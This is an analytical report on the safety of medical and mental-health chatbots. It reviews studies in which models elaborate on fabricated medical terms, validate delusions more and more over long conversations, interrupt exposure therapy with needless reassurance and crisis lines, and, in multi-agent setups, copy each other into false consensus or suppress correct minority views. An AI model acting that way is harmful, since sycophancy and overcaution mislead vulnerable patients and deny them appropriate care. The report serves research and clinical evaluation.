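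*Multi model assurance analysis* (2025), an earlier study from the same hospital, used 300 simulated cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* quotes two of the inventions, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models elaborated on the fabrications in 50% to 82% of their answers. These answers combine the two kinds of error, a false term from the user and a hallucinated explanation from the model. A patient who misremembers the name of a test could get a confident account of what the result means.

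Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that errors fell dramatically when the researchers then added one line warning that the information might be inaccurate. A company could add such a line to its chatbot's hidden instructions today. The warning might also make a model treat genuine details as doubtful, which would be a problem for someone with a rare disease and an unfamiliar test result.

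Better medical knowledge alone won't solve the problem. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used 550 common drugs, each with a brand name and a generic name, to test how models respond to illogical requests for false medical information. Models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise the request as wrong, so an exam that tests only knowledge would miss this failure.

### Agreement that builds over many turns

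A model can answer a question about black salve by citing evidence, but it has no comparable evidence about whether someone's neighbours are watching them. A sympathetic reply is a reasonable first response to a frightened person, but repeated sympathetic replies can reinforce the belief. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. The chatbot validates the user's belief about the neighbours, the user feels understood and shares a more elaborate version, the chatbot validates that too, and the user becomes more convinced. For someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), reassurance drives the loop. Reassurance about contamination brings relief, the relief teaches the person to ask again, and the checking continues.

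Veith Weilnhammer, who led the psychiatric triage study of single messages, also led a study of longer conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. His team gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine models three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out a harmful reply. Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations as a whole, on 13 measures of risk.

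The main measure, "concerning behaviour", runs from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They rose as conversations went on, most steeply in psychosis and mania. Scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same aims. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was an exception, and Grok 4 did worst of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02.

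Anthropic made the winning model, Sonnet 4.5, as well as the model that played the patient and the models that did the marking. To check for favouritism, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below every other model's score in the original test. Favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for its first place, but the size of a score does depend on which models play the patient and do the marking. One of the senior researchers works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the nine models tested.

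As a further check, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges, which correlated with the automated scores at 0.49. Clinicians often disagreed with each other, and two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The automated judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or better and only 1% as clearly artificial.

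The study's two most useful experiments altered conversations that had gone wrong, starting from the first model reply that scored 7 or more. In one, the researchers replaced the user's message just before that reply with a calmer version, and the model's new reply was much less concerning. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the model's reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Later replies were also safer, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. Judging by the test statistics, changing the user's message had about four times as strong an effect as changing the model's reply. The models were largely following the user, but a company can only change the model's replies.

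Fixed tests would not have found this, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that a published set of prompts becomes less useful for judging models once developers train those models on it. Simulated users who improvise avoid that problem, but they aren't typical patients because they are instructed to provoke bad replies. The University of Oxford describes the work as a stress test and warns against reading its results as estimates of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

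Longer conversations were safer in the cancer study but more dangerous in Weilnhammer's, probably because the simulated patients behaved differently. The cancer script moved on to its next line whatever the model had written, while Weilnhammer's patients adapted to each reply and kept pressing, as a person with delusions might.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Simulations* that nobody knows how closely simulated tests resemble real use, so they examined 20,000 real conversations instead. The objection is fair, although several of them work for Slingshot AI, a mental health company with an interest in the answer. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a clinician-designed test of six models that included 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous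 cases. A companion test on eating disorders included cues that users had framed as dieting, discipline or fitness. In these conversations, agreeing with the user looks most like encouragement, and a filter that searches for alarming words would miss them.

### When the safe reply is the wrong one

Making models more cautious could also cause harm. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, using the example of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress long enough to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to offer comfort reinforces the avoidance that the treatment is meant to undo.

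The researchers gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. In one, a client reliving a car crash describes facing oncoming traffic, unable to move. The reference reply is only a question about how distressed the client is. Qwen 3.5 122B replied that the client was safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a similar reply and added a crisis line. When another client recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens, Gemini advised following the instructions of the authorities on the scene, as if the siege were happening now. For three of the models, between 34% and 42% of replies contained the phrase "you are safe".

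Those examples are convincing, but the statistics are weaker. Nearly every model scored close to perfect on acknowledging distress, but at the highest level of risk, which had six scenarios, three of the four models fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. For the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper gives 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another for the same six scenarios. Three other models scored the replies, with no clinicians, and they disagreed badly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.52 for appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because it judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.

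Suhas and colleagues also tried exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist helps a client to question an unhelpful thought. They report the same pattern, but it doesn't seem to hold in their results. Qwen and Gemini, which had kept interrupting the exposure sessions, did nearly as well with an added sentence about distress, such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself", as without it. Sonnet, the best model in the first test, now often added a safety check to the exercise, which judges flagged in 31% of its replies. The researchers count that as interference, but many clinicians would surely want someone to ask a client who has just mentioned self-harm whether they are safe. The researchers also didn't compare a model before and after safety training, so they have shown that these replies don't suit the therapy, but not what caused them.

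The concern holds despite these problems, and it fits the *Nature Medicine* study better than the title suggests. In both, the model offers comfort that helps briefly but reinforces the condition, whether by reassuring someone with OCD or by ending an exposure exercise early. Adding more warmth or more crisis numbers could make either problem worse. Treating the siege as real may still be the less dangerous mistake for a general-purpose chatbot that can't tell a therapy exercise from an emergency, but that doesn't excuse a company that sells the same model as a therapist.

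### What Therabot's trial shows

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. Its developers tested it in a randomised trial of 210 people across the United States, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The trial concerned depression, generalised anxiety and a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms of all three fell significantly, according to a summary by Suhas and colleagues.

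This randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it measured how people felt, not how another model scored the replies. It suggests that this kind of software can do more than flatter or mislead people in distress. It also gives some support to the AMA's concession about purpose-built tools and shows that a trial before wide release is feasible.

It is less clear how long such benefits last. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised chatbot trials with 3,477 participants. On average, chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, both small effects. The researchers detected no substantial effect on either three months later.

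The result doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, even if the underlying technology is similar. A product's training and instructions determine whether it challenges a hopeless thought or sympathises with it. People also bring every kind of problem to a general-purpose chatbot, often without calling it a mental health question. Chatbots built for therapy don't necessarily do better, though. In a 2024 comparison that Suhas and colleagues cite, general-purpose models corrected biased thinking better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the measures.

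A trial of this size also can't rule out rare harms. If n people use a chatbot and none of them comes to serious harm, the highest rate p that is still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if all 210 participants had used Therabot and none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as 1.4%, or one user in 70. Users can improve on average while a few are seriously harmed, and lawsuits over chatbots' advice tend to concern those few. The trial also did not set out to treat psychosis or mania, the two conditions in which Weilnhammer's simulated patients received the most concerning replies.

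## Do several agents make advice safer?

A model can miss an emergency or agree with a mistaken patient, so a developer might have other models check its reply before the patient reads it. Hospitals do something similar when specialists meet to discuss a difficult cancer case, and several research groups have built multi-agent systems that imitate such meetings. Supporters of these systems expect that dividing the work will let each agent concentrate on one part, such as the patient's medicines, and that agents examining a case separately will catch one another's mistakes.

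### How the designs work

The simplest design is a vote. The software sends Ruth's message to three agents, each answers without seeing the others' answers, and the software picks the most common answer. A research system called ReConcile adds rounds of discussion after the first answers. In each round, every agent receives the other agents' answers and explanations and may change its own answer. The software then counts the votes, giving more weight to agents that reported more confidence.

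Other systems give the agents roles and put one of them in charge. MedAgents first chooses specialists for the case, perhaps a cardiologist, a gastroenterologist and a general physician for Ruth. Each specialist writes an analysis, a lead agent combines the analyses into a report, and the specialists review it. If any specialist objects, they start another round. Once they agree or reach the limit on rounds, another agent writes the final answer. ColaCare works much like MedAgents, but its operators fix the roles in advance.

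In Multi-Agent Conversation, or MAC, all the agents act as general medical experts, and a supervisor judges whether they agree. MDAgents sorts questions by difficulty. It gives a basic question to one agent, a harder one to a group of specialists, and the hardest to several teams, each with a leader, that work in sequence.

In some designs, one agent answers and other agents check the answer. HealthcareAgent first decides whether it needs more information and then drafts an analysis. Separate reviewers look for ethical problems, signs of an emergency and medical errors, and a final agent uses their comments to write the response.

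Polaris, a system from Hippocratic AI, applies this idea to live phone calls. In the company's 2024 paper, a primary agent talks to the patient while specialist agents follow the conversation. One covers medicines, another covers laboratory results and vital signs, and another looks for reasons to bring in a human nurse. If a patient mentions taking extra painkillers, the medication agent can check the dose and pass guidance to the primary agent.

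For someone like Ruth, checking could work better than voting. Three voting agents that receive her question about heartburn will probably just answer it. An agent whose only task is to look for emergencies could flag that nobody has asked whether the tightness comes on with effort, and prompt the agent talking to her to ask.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers and three agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever two or three of them are:

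3(0.8²)(0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896

Voting has raised accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Now suppose that in a share c of cases, two of the agents merely copy the third. Accuracy becomes

(1 − c)(0.896) + c(0.8)

which is 84.8% if they copy in half of all cases and 80% if they always copy.

Copying also makes agreement less informative. Independent agents would be unanimous in 52% of cases, and a unanimous answer would be right 98.5% of the time (0.512/0.52). If they copy in half of all cases, they are unanimous 76% of the time, but only 86% of their unanimous answers are right. If they always copy, they always agree and are wrong in one case out of five. This is false consensus, agreement that comes from copying or deference instead of separate checks of the evidence. It is particularly dangerous when a clinician takes three matching answers as three independent opinions.

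Agents can also fail together without copying each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, so the same input can make all of them fail. They conclude that testing each agent by itself can't show that the group is safe. Ruth's agents would share another problem, because none of them would have information about the stairs.

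A checking agent likewise helps less when it shares the speaking agent's blind spots. In an invented example, a speaking agent makes 200 dangerous errors in 10,000 conversations. A checker that catches 90% of them lets 20 reach patients. If the two agents share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the checker catches only 90% of the other 100, and 110 reach patients.

### Six systems against a single model

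In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025, revised 2026), Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested all of these systems except Polaris. They drew 100 questions from each of six collections. Three contained only text: US medical licensing questions, questions about research abstracts, and harder specialist questions. The other three contained questions about medical images, such as X-rays and tissue slides.

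Each system ran on four models for text and four for images, making 14,400 cases. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did both, alongside two other models for text and two for images. The models also answered the same questions alone. Adding up the published results gives these totals, which leave out five questions that one model's content filter blocked:

| System | Correct answers out of 2,395 | Won, tied and lost against the single model (24 comparisons) |
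|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,765 (73.7%) | |
| MAC | 1,780 (74.3%) | 10, 3, 11 |
| ColaCare | 1,779 (74.3%) | 12, 3, 9 |
| MDAgents | 1,773 (74.0%) | 9, 6, 9 |
| ReConcile | 1,763 (73.6%) | 10, 2, 12 |
| MedAgents | 1,755 (73.3%) | 11, 2, 11 |
| HealthcareAgent | 1,681 (70.2%) | 5, 1, 18 |

The best system answered 15 more questions correctly than the single models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gain is much closer to what the arithmetic predicts for agents that copy each other than for agents that check independently.

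Some individual results were much better. ReConcile raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on one set of radiology questions from 69% to 79%, and ColaCare raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the specialist questions from 33% to 41%. All six systems raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the specialist questions by three to seven points, but they all lowered GPT-5.2's score on the research abstracts by five to ten points. At least one system beat the single model in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but a hospital couldn't count on that result, because it has to choose its system before seeing the answers.

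Each team used the same model for every role. This isolates the effect of the discussion, but it puts ReConcile at a disadvantage, because its designers intended it for agents built on different models. The test also favored the teams in one way, because the single model answered once while each team typically called its model many times. Letting the single model answer several times and taking a vote would be a stronger baseline.

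HealthcareAgent, the design most like Polaris, did poorly on exam questions. An exam question about how a drug works contains no emergency for a reviewer to catch, so the result doesn't show that emergency reviewers would fail in a conversation with a patient, though it suggests that extra checks can reduce accuracy.

### What went wrong in the discussions

Zhu and colleagues then looked at how the agents reached their answers. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then read several hundred other logs and found no new types. In the main audit, called MedAgentAudit, a separate agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read each discussion at fixed steps and recorded failures without intervening.

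| Failure | Share of audited cases | Cases audited |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating initial views without adding anything | 98.42% | 9,815 |
| Not using the knowledge of the assigned specialty | 42.73% | 12,451 |
| Accepting a view because of who gave it (authority bias) | 28.76% | 10,056 |
| Choosing specialists who don't suit the case | 22.71% | 2,871 |
| Changing the group's answer between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 545 |
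| Reporting facts or image features that are not there | 16.63% | 12,451 |
| Leaving conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% | 9,815 |
| Overlooking contradictions behind an agreed answer | 5.48% | 10,056 |
| Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% | 10,056 |
| Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% | 12,451 |

The number of audited cases varies because some failures cannot occur in every system. MDAgents gave most questions to a single agent, which left only 476 discussions to audit. ReConcile counts votes, so it has no lead agent that could defer to a specialist. Most discussions ended after one round, and only 545 cases had a later answer from the lead agent to compare with an earlier one.

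The 98.42% figure is the share of audited cases in which any agent repeated itself at any audited step, and most cases had several such steps. The rate per step is 86.89%. Repetition is harmless when the first answer is right. On the licensing questions, agents repeated themselves in 99% of the audited cases, yet the six systems were right about 89% of the time. The finding is good evidence that later agents rarely re-examined the case, but it doesn't mean that 98% of discussions went wrong.

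The 5.11% figure for suppressed minorities, by contrast, understates how often agents suppress a minority when there is one, because it is a share of all audited cases, including those in which every agent agreed. In the second and third rounds, which discussions usually reached because agents still disagreed, the rate was between 17% and 19% at each step.

The auditor found authority bias more often in later rounds of discussion. It appeared in 35.30% of 4,802 first-round syntheses, 63.23% of 310 in the second round and 68.75% of 96 in the third. Most of the easy cases had ended before the later rounds, so these numbers don't show that another round makes the bias worse in the same case.

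The rate of authority bias also depended heavily on the material and the model. It affected about 14% of text cases and 44% of image cases. In text cases, the rate was about 3% with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash and 34% with Qwen-3, a small open model. A company that uses a strong model and whose patients communicate in words should therefore expect less authority bias than the headline figure suggests. Repetition affected more than 94% of cases with every model, including the strong ones.

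The auditor also made mistakes. For each type of failure, medical experts checked 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not, with three experts judging each step. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found failures in six of the 200 unflagged steps. They rejected seven of the 20 flags for authority bias and three of the 20 for repetition. If the same share of all authority bias flags were wrong, the true rate would be closer to 19% than 29%, although 20 flags is a small sample and the experts agreed only moderately about what counts as authority bias.

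### From a wrong premise to a unanimous answer

One published failure involved a question about which enzyme a baby lacked. The baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting baby foods.

MedAgents, running on Qwen-3, assigned the case to agents for paediatrics, genetics and neonatology. All three chose galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk. Their shared reason was that baby foods had introduced lactose into the child's diet. But breast milk and ordinary formula contain lactose, so a baby with galactosaemia would normally have fallen ill within days of birth. This baby fell ill after starting foods that often contain fruit, which points to the correct answer, hereditary fructose intolerance.

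The lead agent wrote that all three specialists agreed and that neonatology provided further support, and it called the lactose in baby food the critical trigger. It did not compare the diagnosis with the timing in the question, and the team's final answer was galactosaemia. The three specialists were one model that had made the same mistake three times, but the lead agent's summary presented their agreement as corroboration. A parent who acted on the answer might have stopped giving the baby milk and kept giving the fruit.

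In another case, the discussion turned a right answer into a wrong one. An agent correctly identified the part of the skull in a photograph, but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp and the scene as an operation. None of the agents corrected these errors, and they later all agreed on the wrong answer.

Simple rules for settling disagreements, such as following the majority or the relevant specialist, don't solve the problem. One team had to judge whether the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, and its radiology agent correctly said they were. The lead agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but sided with the cardiology and internal medicine agents because they were in the majority. In a case about a pelvic scan, another lead agent followed radiology against two other specialists. The auditor counted the first decision as suppression of a minority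 and the second as authority bias. In both cases the lead agent should have looked at the image again.

### Failed and successful discussions

Nearly every discussion in the audit contained some failure, but not every failure need lead to a wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on which ones do. The October study covers 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects. The researchers built a classification of failures from 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on open models, several of them small.

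In 94.9% of these failed discussions, agents did not recover from an error or take up a correction. In 83.4%, the way the group reached agreement was faulty. The researchers also found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful discussions they examined. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful discussions, at 35%. Agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. They kept a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones.

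Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a group that corrects its errors will usually end up with the right answer. But the results fit well with the audit's finding that agents seldom re-examine a case, because Pitre and colleagues show that groups often fail when nobody corrects an early mistake. Their study also shows more clearly what happens to lone dissenters. Agents that began in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of all discussions and failed in 13.5%, so they prevailed about three times in ten.

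Discussion also helped. The agents replaced a wrong initial majority with the right answer in 21% of discussions and lost a correct majority in only 4%. On medical questions the figures were 56% and 0.4%, the best result for debate in either study. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because only 7% of the medical discussions began with a correct majority, whereas in the audit even the small Qwen model got 81% of licensing questions right by itself. The improvement may therefore be partly due to how the researchers posed the questions or scored the first answers.

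### Systems that speak to patients

None of these agents talked to a patient. In the Oxford trial, a model's exam scores barely predicted how well people did when they used it. The audits can show that agents fail to check one another, but not how often this would harm someone who rings a clinic about a new medicine.

The main published evidence on a multi-agent system in conversation comes from Hippocratic AI's tests of its own system, Polaris. For the 2024 paper, more than 1,100 US nurses and 130 physicians posed as patients, spoke to Polaris and rated it. Overall, Polaris did about as well as human nurses on medical safety, readiness for clinical work, quality of conversation and bedside manner. In separate tests of specialist tasks, its checking agents did better than GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now long out of date.

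This evaluation is closer to real use than exam questions are, because the callers could interrupt, ask for clarification and leave things out. But nurses who play patients know which symptoms matter, so, like the simulated patients in Oxford, they may be a poor substitute for the public. Hippocratic AI also evaluated its own product. And we can't determine from a comparison with nurses how much the checking agents contributed, because the company had also trained its models specifically for these conversations. To measure that, researchers would need to test the speaking agent with and without its checkers on the same callers, and count the dangerous errors in each condition.

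Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, also describes its software as a multi-agent system, but that label is a poor guide to safety. One product's "medication agent" might look up doses in a database, while another's might be a second copy of the speaking model with a different instruction. Only the database lookup gives the system information that the speaking model may lack.

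### Evidence checks, dissent and logs

Better access to evidence has the strongest support of any proposed remedy. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents, the failure rate on two sets of general-knowledge questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a minority that had the right answer. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Putting one agent in charge made groups switch between answers less often but did not make them fail less often. Developers should therefore probably improve what agents can look up before adding more agents.

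Zhu and colleagues propose that the lead agent compare each claim with the original case before using it. In one of their examples, an agent first concluded that intubating patients in a helicopter was as effective as elsewhere, because a study had found no significant difference in success. On review, it noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the wrong passage, and that speed also mattered. It then changed to the correct answer. The researchers have not tested whether requiring such checks makes teams more accurate.

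Pitre and colleagues tested an early-warning program that uses patterns in the agents' answers and stated confidence to predict whether a group is about to agree too soon. It predicted correctly in 66% of discussions, compared with 56% for a program that never gives a warning. It missed about three in ten of the cases it was meant to catch, and the researchers did not test whether acting on its warnings improved the answers. They advise against relying on stated confidence alone, because it rose even when the agents were wrong.

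A system could also keep the agents' disagreements instead of resolving them, an option that is most attractive for emergencies. Suppose that three independent agents each miss 10% of emergencies and raise a false alarm in 5% of other cases. A majority vote would miss 2.8% of emergencies and raise false alarms in 0.7% of other cases. If any one agent could send the patient to hospital, the group would miss only 0.1% of emergencies, but false alarms would rise to 14.3%. Developers would again have to decide how many unnecessary trips to hospital to accept for each emergency caught. If the agents copy one another, neither rule improves on a single agent.

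For systems that advise clinicians, Zhu and colleagues want each answer to come with a readable record of the evidence behind each claim, the votes, the dissenting arguments, and any contradictions the agents left unresolved. They advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous answer as a hypothesis to check. Such a record would have let a doctor see that the three agents had all made the same claim about lactose, but Ruth would have had nobody to read it for her. Reading the record would also take time, and a system that leaves clinicians to settle the agents' disagreements still depends on the human checking it might have reduced.

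## Does a clinician's review catch the errors?

The nurse who answered Ruth on Monday started from a drafted paragraph about diet. She could have deleted it and called Ruth instead. Supporters of oversight accept that models make mistakes, but expect a trained person with that freedom to stop the dangerous ones. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter", but also warns that people do not always review a model's output effectively or consistently.

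### How drafted replies work

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of Epic's drafting tool that Stanford tried in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each patient's message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the message, a few facts from the record, such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, and could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

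A doctor at UC San Diego used the tool well in an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). A patient's knee had improved but an elbow hurt, and the model's draft suggested a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only the sentence about the knee and explained that an X-ray would probably show little without a recent injury, and that they wanted to examine the elbow first.

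Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Ruth's nurse would show it if she approved the paragraph about diet because it read well, even though the record on the same screen listed high blood pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described this tendency in aviation. Its discussion adds that fluent, assured writing may make the problem worse, though the studies it covers did not test this.

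### Time and workload

Hospitals adopted drafting tools mainly because staff were struggling to keep up with patients' messages. In Stanford's five-week pilot, 162 clinicians used the draft in an average of 20% of replies where one was available. They spent no less time on messages, but their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the improvement.

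UC San Diego's study had a better design. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get the tool immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not have it. Across 10,679 replies, the tool increased reading time by 22% and reply length by 18%, but did not significantly change writing time. In the group that started first, the median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. In that time, doctors read both the patient's message and the draft, though they could also check the draft while editing it.

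Both pilots used models from 2023, but later studies have found similar problems. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, and the time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The analysis found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work.

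### Mistakes that doctors let through

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. The doctors judged that the unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one more. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey its urgency.

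The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies but told the patient to come in less often. The researchers sorted the content into ten categories and found no significant difference between the drafts and the edited versions, while the doctors' own replies were clearly different. Two doctors who edited the same draft also agreed much more about what to include (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than two doctors writing alone (0.10).

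That consistency is good if the draft is right, and a longer reply may help a patient. But Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own, as intended. The harm ratings apply to the drafts before editing, so we can't tell from them how many dangerous errors the doctors removed.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors by planting them in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, and that four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis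 error. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. One doctor caught all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

The exercise was small, and no doctors answered the same messages without drafts, so some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Experiments on diagnosis have isolated the effect of bad advice more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers chose the error rate, making the suggestions wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

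Training does not seem to remove the problem. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could consult a model. Those whose model gave flawed advice on three of the cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose model was accurate throughout. Bihorac also cites a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians that, unlike Biro's, measured how accurate clinicians were without AI. Systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had used did little to help.

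Human review can work well in other settings. *For the record*, a review of clinical dictation, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who corrects a dictated note may remember what the speaker said or be able to listen again, and a garbled word is easy to see. *For the record* also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Ruth's summary left out the stairs, the jaw and the sweating, but contained no false statement for the nurse to correct.

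### Better drafts and less careful readers

Developers can improve the drafts that clinicians review. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems that the Mayo Clinic manages itself. In the clinic's systems, one model searches the hospital's records and the radiotherapy database for relevant facts, and GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 real messages from early 2026 without knowing which system had produced them. They judged that about 70% of the clinic's drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the questions became harder, while the completeness of the clinic's drafts hardly changed.

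Access to more of the record is a likely reason for the difference, though the systems also differed in other ways. But a clinician's judgement that a draft needs no editing is weak evidence that it is safe, since the doctors in Biro's study judged the same of drafts with planted errors. The six clinicians in Cao and colleagues' study agreed reasonably well about empathy (0.61) but poorly about correctness (0.25), which matters more for safety. The researchers did not measure editing time or patients' health, and they say they have not established clinical safety.

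Even a good draft can leave serious errors in the messages that patients receive. In an invented example, 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss 60% of those. The share of messages that still carry one is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%

Out of 10,000 messages, reviewers would stop 200 serious errors and let 300 through.

A better model would lower the 5% error rate but might raise the 60% miss rate, because people check less carefully when they rarely find anything. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their exercise, where most of the drafts were sound. Suppose that only 1% of drafts contained a serious error and reviewers missed 90% of them. Only 0.9% of messages would then contain a serious error after review, which is much safer for patients, but the reviewers would stop only ten errors in 10,000 messages. The improvement would come from the model, and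 a hospital might reasonably question whether the review was worth paying for.

### The comparison with unaided clinicians

To decide whether to use drafts, a hospital also needs to know how often clinicians make serious errors when they write replies alone. The 3% in the example is an improvement if clinicians would make a serious error in 4% of their own replies, but drafts have made care worse if that rate is 2%. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* reports a similar argument from Rodman and Zwaan, who want researchers to ask whether a clinician and a model together do better than human reasoning alone.

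A trial could randomly assign patients' messages to clinicians with drafts or without them, and ask other doctors to judge the replies without knowing how they were written. The judges could also rate the unedited drafts, which no patient would receive, to show how much the review had contributed. Serious errors are rare, so the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

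n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

messages. For 3% and 4%, that is about 5,300 per group, or more if each clinician answers many of them. Biro's exercise had 18 drafts. A trial in Kenya has compared clinicians with and without a model's advice, but the model advised them during visits and did not draft messages.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 sets from Stanford, each with a patient's message, the model's draft and the clinician's reply. Researchers can already learn what clinicians change by comparing the drafts with the replies. But an error that a clinician sends unchanged looks the same in that comparison as a good draft, so someone must also check the replies against the patient's case.

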